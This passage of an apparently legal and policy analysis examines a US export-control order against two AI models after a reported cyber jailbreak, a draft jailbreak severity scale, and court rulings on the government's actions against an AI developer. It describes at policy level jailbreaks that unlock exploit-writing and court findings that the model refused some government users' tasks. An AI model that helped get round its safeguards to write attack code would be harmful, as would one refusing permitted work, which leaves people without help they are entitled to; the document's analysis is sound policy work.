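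*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* replies that each new model can look harmless beside the last one while the total danger grows. The decision rule shows the error in judging models one at a time. Suppose five models would each let attackers do the same harm of 10*K*, and restricting any one of them costs *K*. An order against one prevents almost no harm, because attackers switch to the other four. An order against all five prevents the whole harm and costs 5*K*, so it is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 0.5.

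A regulator who considers the five models one at a time would restrict none of them, even if the danger were certain. Low marginal risk is therefore a good defence against an order that names one model, but a poor one against a rule that covers the group. An agency may lack the power to restrict the whole group, especially if some of the models are foreign or anyone can download them, but an order against the one developer it can reach would still do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

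### Grading jailbreaks

In June the government had to decide how much one jailbreak mattered, without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic proposed a severity scale when the order ended and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Scorers rate a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the points.

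| Criterion | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
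| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic treats the sum as a minimum, so scorers may raise the level, for instance if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, but not lower it.

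Because the scores are added, a technique that gives an attacker very little could still score high if it is well known and easy to use. Addition makes sense if each point multiplies the harm, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. Anthropic does intend each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But the sum also assumes that a point for discoverability multiplies the harm about as much as a point for capability gain, and that needs checking against real incidents.

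The scale measures marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbroken model that found it would get a serious rating. The same output today gets CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is the right way to judge whether one jailbreak calls for urgent action, but a bad way to track the overall danger, because a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases something equally dangerous.

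Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 or close to it, because Anthropic reproduced it with weaker models, which the first version of the scale expressly counts as existing tools. That score would have cleared Anthropic, which wrote the scale. The reasoning is still sound, but the result depends on replications that Anthropic ran itself. If the other five companies that contacted officials did unlock the model's full cyber abilities, their findings would score much higher.

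The developer should therefore not decide the final score. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that AI companies contest the severity of jailbreaks researchers bring them and set their own timelines for fixes. Most companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. The article credits Anthropic with a more open programme for Fable 5, in which anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and may also report it to other affected developers.

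Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with three systems used in software security. CVSS rates how severe a software flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend what to do about it. Security teams came to need all three because a moderate flaw under active attack is often more urgent than a severe one that nobody exploits. Anthropic's scale rates severity and partly covers the likelihood of exploitation. It therefore gives a rough idea of *aH* in the decision rule, but it leaves out what would be lost by restricting the model and how sure anyone is that the report is correct.

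*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. With the Forum's backing, several companies are more likely to score the same jailbreak the same way, but Forum members will still be grading their own products unless someone outside does the scoring.

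A high score would be a good reason to start a government test. For example, if an independent tester confirmed a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above, officials could demand access to the model within days and try the same technique on its main rivals. A severe jailbreak that works on only one model could justify a short-term order against that model while its developer fixes the flaw. If the jailbreak works on all of them, officials should ask every developer for a fix.

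## Did export control law allow an order against one model?

Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict a single AI model without showing that it ranks above others. It is less clear whether the law lets the department stop foreigners from using models that never left Anthropic's servers, which was the main effect of the June 12 order. No court ruled on the question before the department withdrew the order.

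Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers emerging and foundational technologies. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, covers military-intelligence uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the regulations under the Act.

### The power over emerging technologies

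Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Secretary impose "interim controls" on a technology, including by informing one person that an export needs a licence. That describes an is-informed letter well. But the text in the U.S. Code limits the power to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments. Officials must find that the technology is "essential to the national security of the United States". They must also allow a period for public comment and take into account:

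- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how controls would affect its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

To decide how strict a control should be, the Secretary must also consider which countries are already restricted and who might use the technology and for what purpose.

These requirements do not include a capability ranking. Officials must take foreign development and spread into account, which resembles a marginal-risk test because a control on Fable 5 achieves less if the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 can do the same work. But officials can still impose a control when foreign rivals have caught up.

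Probably no one completed this process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it. Kessler may be right that an is-informed letter itself needs no review by other agencies, but the Act still requires several departments to identify the technology first. Commerce would have to show that an earlier process had identified a broader category that includes these models.

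### The power over military-intelligence uses

Section 744.22(b) requires much less preparation. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use by certain countries or reach their military-intelligence bodies. The rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), names such bodies in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. It covers only the intelligence arms of armed services and national guards. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a separate rule.

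This power doesn't depend on a ranking either. It applies to any item subject to the regulations, so even a mediocre model could qualify if the wrong people were likely to get it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, concludes that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk a factual basis in the public record. That seems right for Mythos 5, given Anthropic's own claims about it. For Fable 5, it depends on how easily a foreign intelligence service could get past the safeguards.

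BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so after such a finding Anthropic could expect a refusal unless it gave officials a reason to make an exception.

Conflicting benchmarks therefore cause Commerce little difficulty under either power. It needs evidence that the model is dangerous and, for the second power, evidence about who might get it.

### Is a model "technology"?

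The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. A blueprint for a missile part clearly fits that definition, but it is harder to show that an AI model does. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition in the regulations does include "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant AI models like these.

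In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished three things the order might control. He thought export control law best fit the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

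The order might instead control the model's answers. If Fable 5 writes working attack code, that code could be information necessary for developing a cyber tool that the regulations already cover. The advantage of this theory is that the user plainly receives something. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. The letter also did not say which controlled tools the answers would help to build.

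Lastly, the order might control any use of the running model. This seems to be the letter's meaning, though this reading has the least support in earlier practice.

The label "technology" matters a great deal for foreign nationals inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. It matters less for the military-intelligence power, which also covers software.

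### Is remote use an export?

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer's remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

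The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on Fable 5's answers and may eventually acquire much of what Fable 5 can do. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

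The comparison helps but does not settle the question, because distillation may be much more practical than recovering source code. A better answer is that distillation takes many queries, so the risk of distillation could justify controls on bulk use but is a poor reason to stop one programmer in Canada from asking for help with a bug.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat it as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators may also pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they are the agency's own reading of its rules over several years.

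### From ten countries to the whole world

The military-intelligence rule applies to ten countries, but the June order covered foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule "without precedent". Is-informed letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used them to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China.

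An order covering every transfer to every foreigner is also hard to reconcile with the words "specific exports". The users it cut off included UK AISI, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The models were unlikely to reach Chinese military intelligence through a British government laboratory.

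The government can answer that it could not have limited the order by country. A Russian officer can open an account from Germany under a false name, and since Anthropic couldn't check nationality, every account carried some risk of diversion. An order limited to citizens of the ten countries might have forced the same shutdown.

The Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code helps this argument. It calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction", which suggests Congress cared more about what foreigners obtain than about how they obtain it. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. On this reading, officials who fear that a jailbreak has exposed dangerous abilities should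 stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

This is a respectable argument for a short emergency order on Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. It is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations had that model, and Commerce later settled for a list of approved users. The argument also has no obvious limit. Most companies that sell software online can't verify their customers' nationality, so BIS could use it to turn almost any rule about a few countries into a worldwide one.

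### What a court could review

Many of these objections would be serious in an ordinary challenge to a US agency, where a court applying the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) asks whether the agency followed the right procedure, read the law correctly and explained its decision. But *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts functions under the export control law from nearly all of this. The exemption covers the APA's rules on public notice and comment and on judicial review, including arbitrary-and-capricious review. The comment period in section 4817 still applies, because it comes from the export control law itself.

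The leading decision on what remains is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment without the required licences, and the company settled for $500,000. FedEx then sued, arguing that Commerce had no power to hold it liable for helping with an illegal export it didn't know about. The court accepted that FedEx could bring an ultra vires claim, meaning a claim that an agency has acted outside its legal powers. Such a claim is available only if:

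- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review
- there is no other procedure for reviewing the claim
- the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In ruling against FedEx, the court called an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and wrote that ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough. It added that courts owe the government substantial deference on national security.

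The D.C. Circuit (2022) heard another challenge under the same Act that month. Commerce had restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the Act did not allow restrictions based on human rights and that Commerce had broken its own regulations. The court upheld the refusal to suspend the restriction, according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*.

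Measured against this test, the objections to the June order look quite different:

| Objection | Source of the limit | Prospects in an ultra vires claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use is not an export | Mainly BIS's own opinions and rules | Poor, unless the Act's text clearly excludes it |
| A rule about ten countries can't support a worldwide order | A regulation | Poor |
| The government never identified the technology through the required process | The Act | Better, if the facts are right |
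| A model is "informational material", which the Act protects | The Act | Uncertain |

The objection about informational material has received too little attention. US sanctions law bars the president from restricting such material, a limit that reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. The Harvard Law Review essay says that export control regulations lack this limit. But under section 4817, the Secretary "may not control" technology described in the sanctions provision that contains the limit. The D.C. Circuit looks for this kind of specific prohibition. It is unclear, however, whether a system that writes new answers, including attack code, counts as informational material.

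The two objections based on the Act concern only section 4817, so even if a court accepted both, the order could survive on the military-intelligence power alone. The order would therefore probably have survived an ultra vires claim in the D.C. Circuit, even if Commerce's reading of the law was wrong.

According to the FedEx opinion, an earlier decision allows courts in ultra vires cases to uphold an agency's action only on the justification the agency gave at the time. Government lawyers defending the order might therefore have been unable to replace the letter's broad claim about the models with the more promising theory about the models' answers.

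Constitutional claims also remain possible. FedEx argued that liability without knowledge violated its right to due process. The lower court considered that claim but rejected it under a lenient test, which requires only that a rule have a rational basis. The free-speech objection to restricting a model's answers could also reach a court as a constitutional claim, without relying on section 4817.

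### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers, rather than Anthropic itself, brought the case that tested the order. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadian nationals who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225).

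Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It alleged that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main US sanctions law), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

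The exemption would have been a direct obstacle to Legion's APA claim. Its claim under sanctions law had a different problem, because the letter relied on export control law. Its remaining argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and to succeed it would have had to meet the demanding test from the FedEx case. Legion did have a direct connection to the order, because its Canadian developers were foreign nationals whom Anthropic could no longer serve without a licence.

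Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Even if Legion had continued, the government could have argued that the case was moot. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and once an agency withdraws an order, a judge usually has nothing left to cancel. In the government contracting case *Crowley Government Services, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2025), for example, Crowley had challenged some terms in a request for proposals, and the government later removed them. Both sides then asked the appeals court to set aside the earlier judgment and send the case back for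 dismissal as moot.

A court may still continue with a case if the government stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, or if the same plaintiff is likely to face another order too short to challenge in time. Legion would have had a fair argument under both exceptions, because the controls lasted 18 days and Commerce had reserved the right to bring them back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the firm that represented Legion, adds that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The government could have replied that a second order was speculative, since it would depend on new events or on Anthropic breaking its commitments.

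The available remedy may also be of little use to anyone harmed by a short order. The FedEx opinion describes ultra vires review as a way to obtain an injunction, so such review would not have compensated Legion for the 18 days it lost. If Commerce withdraws an order before a judge rules, it may never have to defend the order's legality, and customers may have no practical way to recover their losses.

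### A published control for every model

Commerce could instead publish a control that describes dangerous models by their technical properties. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the department's control list, once officials have worked out which technical parameters matter. The control might cover any model that completes a stated share of exploit-development tasks with its safeguards off and within a stated token budget. A developer could test its own model against that description before release. The rule might cover only one model at first, but it would also cover a competitor's model once it reached the same level.

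For such a control, the president would also have to notify two congressional committees in advance and explain its purpose, as section 4821 requires for any proposed amendment to the export regulations. A letter to one company doesn't trigger that duty. If Commerce relied on section 4817, it would also have to complete the identification and public comment process that it may have skipped in June.

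The main objection is speed, because a dangerous jailbreak may need a response within hours, and officials can't draft parameters, collect comments and check the tests in that time. But the Act allows interim controls, so once the government had identified a category of models, Commerce could send letters on the same day to every developer whose model met a provisional description, and then publish a permanent rule. Just Security notes that is-informed letters have often preceded broader public restrictions.

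Commerce would need to revise the parameters regularly, because every leading model may reach a given level within six months of the first. Commerce might also want to classify the exact limit, as the NSA does, but developers would then find it harder to tell in advance whether the control covered their models.

Even if Commerce published a control listing every advanced model by its technical properties, it might still lack the power to stop a foreign customer from prompting one remotely. Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. BIS could also try to redefine "export" by regulation, but a challenger could then argue that the new definition exceeded the agency's statutory authority.

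## What do US courts demand when the government singles out one company?

The Commerce Department's June order largely escaped ordinary court review because it fell under export control law. An order under most other federal laws would face arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. A restriction under a future AI statute would face the same review unless Congress exempted it too.

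No court seems to have applied this test to an order based on a model's measured abilities. The closest precedents involve disputed science and companies that the government called security risks. They suggest that an agency can restrict one model while tests disagree, provided it openly addresses the results that contradict its position.

### The general test

The standard statement of the test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that nearly all carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. An agency also loses if it relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, if its explanation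 contradicts its own evidence, or if the explanation is too implausible to pass for expert judgement.

Courts ask for little evidence. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the Pentagon's decision to list DJI, a drone maker, as a "Chinese military company". The Pentagon had relied on a news article about the benefits of a government programme to which DJI belonged, and inferred that DJI was receiving state subsidies. The court accepted the inference, explaining that judges must uphold a finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if they would have decided differently themselves.

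By that standard, one well-run hacking test could be enough to show that a model is dangerous. An agency also needs less evidence if it makes a weaker claim. If officials think there is a one-in-three chance that a model can break into defended networks, they need only show evidence of that risk, without proving that the model can do it. The wording of the statute determines whether such a risk is enough for an order.

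Courts are stricter about reasons. They normally review a decision based on the reasons the agency gave at the time and the documents it had before it, known as the administrative record. In the Pentagon's report on DJI, officials had blacked out all but the heading of the section on how the company contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because it was unclear whether the Pentagon had relied on that evidence. The appeals court let the trial judge read the classified version next, so a secret test score could support an order against an AI model even if the developer never saw the score.

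Judges sometimes consider evidence that an agency left out of the record. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that the judge considered an article the Pentagon had added three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment. The Pentagon swore that it had relied on the article and left it out by mistake. An agency could not claim to have relied on a benchmark that it ran after issuing its order.

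### When experts or tests disagree

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam pointed to a memo by state biologists and a federal soil survey. Both suggested the dam would do more environmental harm than the Army Corps of Engineers had expected. The Corps had experts examine the new information and decided it didn't call for another environmental study. The Supreme Court upheld the decision. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more convincing. Judges must still check that the agency weighed the contrary information.

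In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody could be sure. The commission's open discussion of this uncertainty helped its case.

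An agency can also win in court with incomplete data. The Federal Communications Commission relaxed limits on media ownership with only patchy data on how this would affect female and minority owners. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that agencies have no general duty to run their own studies, and that the commission had made a reasonable prediction from the data it had.

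Conflicting benchmarks therefore don't defeat an order by themselves. Suppose an agency restricts Mythos Preview under an ordinary statute, and its record includes CAISI's hacking tests, in which the model clearly beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but scored slightly lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The order's chances in court would depend on the agency's written explanation.

| The agency's explanation | Likely result |
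|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is the strongest model at hacking (no mention of CTF-Archive-Diamond) | The agency loses, because it ignored contrary evidence in its own files |
| Exploit development is the most worrying ability, Mythos Preview clearly leads at it, and the gap on the other test could be chance | The agency wins |
| Neither test resembles a defended network, but they are the best available and the agency's experts expect the lead to carry over | The agency probably wins, because this is a reasonable prediction |
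| Mythos Preview has weaker safeguards (no evidence except the two capability scores) | The agency loses, because the scores don't measure safeguards |

The same two results can support an order or defeat it. How much a court defers also depends on who made the judgement. CAISI and the NSA have experts who can interpret a hacking test, but an official who acts on a phone call has no expert judgement for a court to defer to.

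An agency has no general duty to look for contrary results, so a developer should submit them before the decision. The developer can do that only if it knows a decision is coming.

### Anthropic's victory in California

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced the most detailed ruling on a government action against an AI developer. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. That section lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them.

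On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The case was about a label on a company, not a measured capability, and Lin compared no benchmarks. The Pentagon wanted Claude to have fewer restrictions, which was nearly the opposite of the Commerce Department's complaint in June.

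The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated March 2, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but nothing in the record explained how. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, that deployed models don't change on their own, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first.

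The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, which left it no technical reason for singling out Anthropic. Its lawyers had argued at a July hearing that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That argument, if true, applies equally to OpenAI's models. The only remaining difference was that officials said they didn't trust Anthropic.

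Section 3252 requires a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress of which ones the Pentagon considered. Hegseth made the finding in a stock phrase and sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any alternative. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude through normal procurement, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Most statutes don't require such a finding or explanation. But a regulator that banned a model without considering a deadline for fixing the flaw, or a block on new customers, might still lose in court, as the car safety agency did in State Farm, for failing to consider an obvious alternative.

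The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael wrote that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's true concern.

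The Pentagon had also bypassed the under secretary for intelligence, whose risk assessment its rules require. Michael, who runs research and engineering, supplied the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had amended the rules. This would weaken a claim to deference under Marsh, since an agency's experts are more convincing when they aren't involved in the dispute.

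Judge Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement defending the company's position, and the sanctions came the next day. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without criticizing it publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under the same usage limits for two years without raising a security concern.

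She concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for it appeared contrived. In Anthropic's case, officials' behaviour didn't fit their stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

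Evidence of this kind could matter in a capability case too. If the June order had faced ordinary review, a challenger could have argued that the stated reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, was not the real one, citing the remark that a more cooperative Anthropic would have avoided the order. The government could have answered that a slow fix adds to the danger. A retaliation claim would be harder to make than in the Pentagon case, because how a company handles a jailbreak is mostly conduct rather than speech.

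Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so a company that wins such a case can still lose the government's business. According to MeriTalk, Michael had said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

### The opposite result in Washington

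The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, section 4713 of title 41, which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

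| | Section 3252 (California) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product, or extract data |
| The court's view of the evidence | No real basis to suspect sabotage | Ample support for a security risk |
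| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The wording explains part of the difference. It is hard to describe a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks as an adversary engaged in sabotage, but the company does control how its product works. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks.

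The courts also read similar facts differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem. Both courts considered an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin gave them little weight because Anthropic took no action and told the Pentagon it had no objection. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

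This is a prediction about a company's future behaviour, based on a few past events. A regulator with good test results would usually have stronger evidence, so the ruling should encourage any agency defending a restriction on a model. But the court was applying a statute that requires only a risk and concerns what the government buys, so the ruling gives less support to an order that stops private customers from using a model.

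In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry group CCIA calls the outcome troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

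In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling as well. The two results can formally coexist because they concern different laws. The government made this point to the D.C. Circuit in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

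### Evidence that was too weak

The Pentagon has also lost cases solely because its evidence was weak. In January 2021 it listed Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, as a Chinese military company under an earlier law. It relied largely on the company's investments in 5G and AI, and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given the company's founder for service to the state. A federal judge in Washington blocked the designation in March. Investing in 5G and AI was common among consumer electronics companies, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. The Pentagon dropped the designation in May.

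Evidence that applies to many companies is a weak reason to single one out. If Anthropic's replication of Amazon's report is right, the exploit code that Fable 5 wrote is evidence of this kind, and an agency that relied on it alone would be in a similar position to the Pentagon's in the Xiaomi case.

Specific evidence can also be too weak. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), the Pentagon gave three reasons for listing a drug-research company. A Chinese state aviation group held 5.32% of the company through a fund, the company had allegedly carried out studies with universities under a defence agency's supervision, and a subsidiary had done one study with a military hospital. The Pentagon argued that each reason was enough by itself. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found factual problems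 with all three and temporarily blocked the designation on August 7.

A week later, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's inference about DJI's subsidies under the same statute. The article about DJI supported the Pentagon's conclusion, while the judge in WuXi's case found that the Pentagon's reasons did not match the record. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake by citing a successful attack on UK AISI's undefended network as proof that a model can break into defended ones. Officials could defend using the same result if they called it evidence of a risk and explained why they expected the ability to carry over.

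### Notice and the unclassified evidence

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away a company's property or liberty. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy uses. For security reasons, President Obama ordered the company to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that the company could still challenge the procedure. A developer facing an export control order could make the same due process argument.

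A company must first show that it has lost something the Constitution protects. Ralls could show this because it owned the wind farm projects. A listed company may still own everything it had before, so it usually has to show that the government both damaged its reputation and changed its legal rights. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a Chinese maker of laser sensors met this test because the listing automatically excluded it from certain government contracts. DJI had lost on the same issue four days earlier. It argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its business, which was implausible because it led the drone market.

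An American developer would have a good claim if an order stopped it from selling a model it had already released, because it would lose the use of its product and might have to break contracts. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin found that Anthropic's loss of eligibility for government work was enough. She also found that a hearing would have been useful, because the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models.

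In an emergency, the government can act first and hear the company later. But in Hesai's case, Judge Garcia wrote that a general appeal to national security isn't enough, and that officials must explain why advance notice would do harm in the particular case. The Pentagon said that companies given notice might hide their ties to the Chinese state. The court found this unconvincing for Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was considering it.

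Telling the developer about a jailbreak is even harder to call harmful, because only the developer can fix the flaw in a closed model. The better argument for urgency is that attackers may use the flaw during any delay. That could justify an immediate shutdown followed by a prompt hearing, but it doesn't explain why officials would withhold the technical details from the developer, as Anthropic says they did in June.

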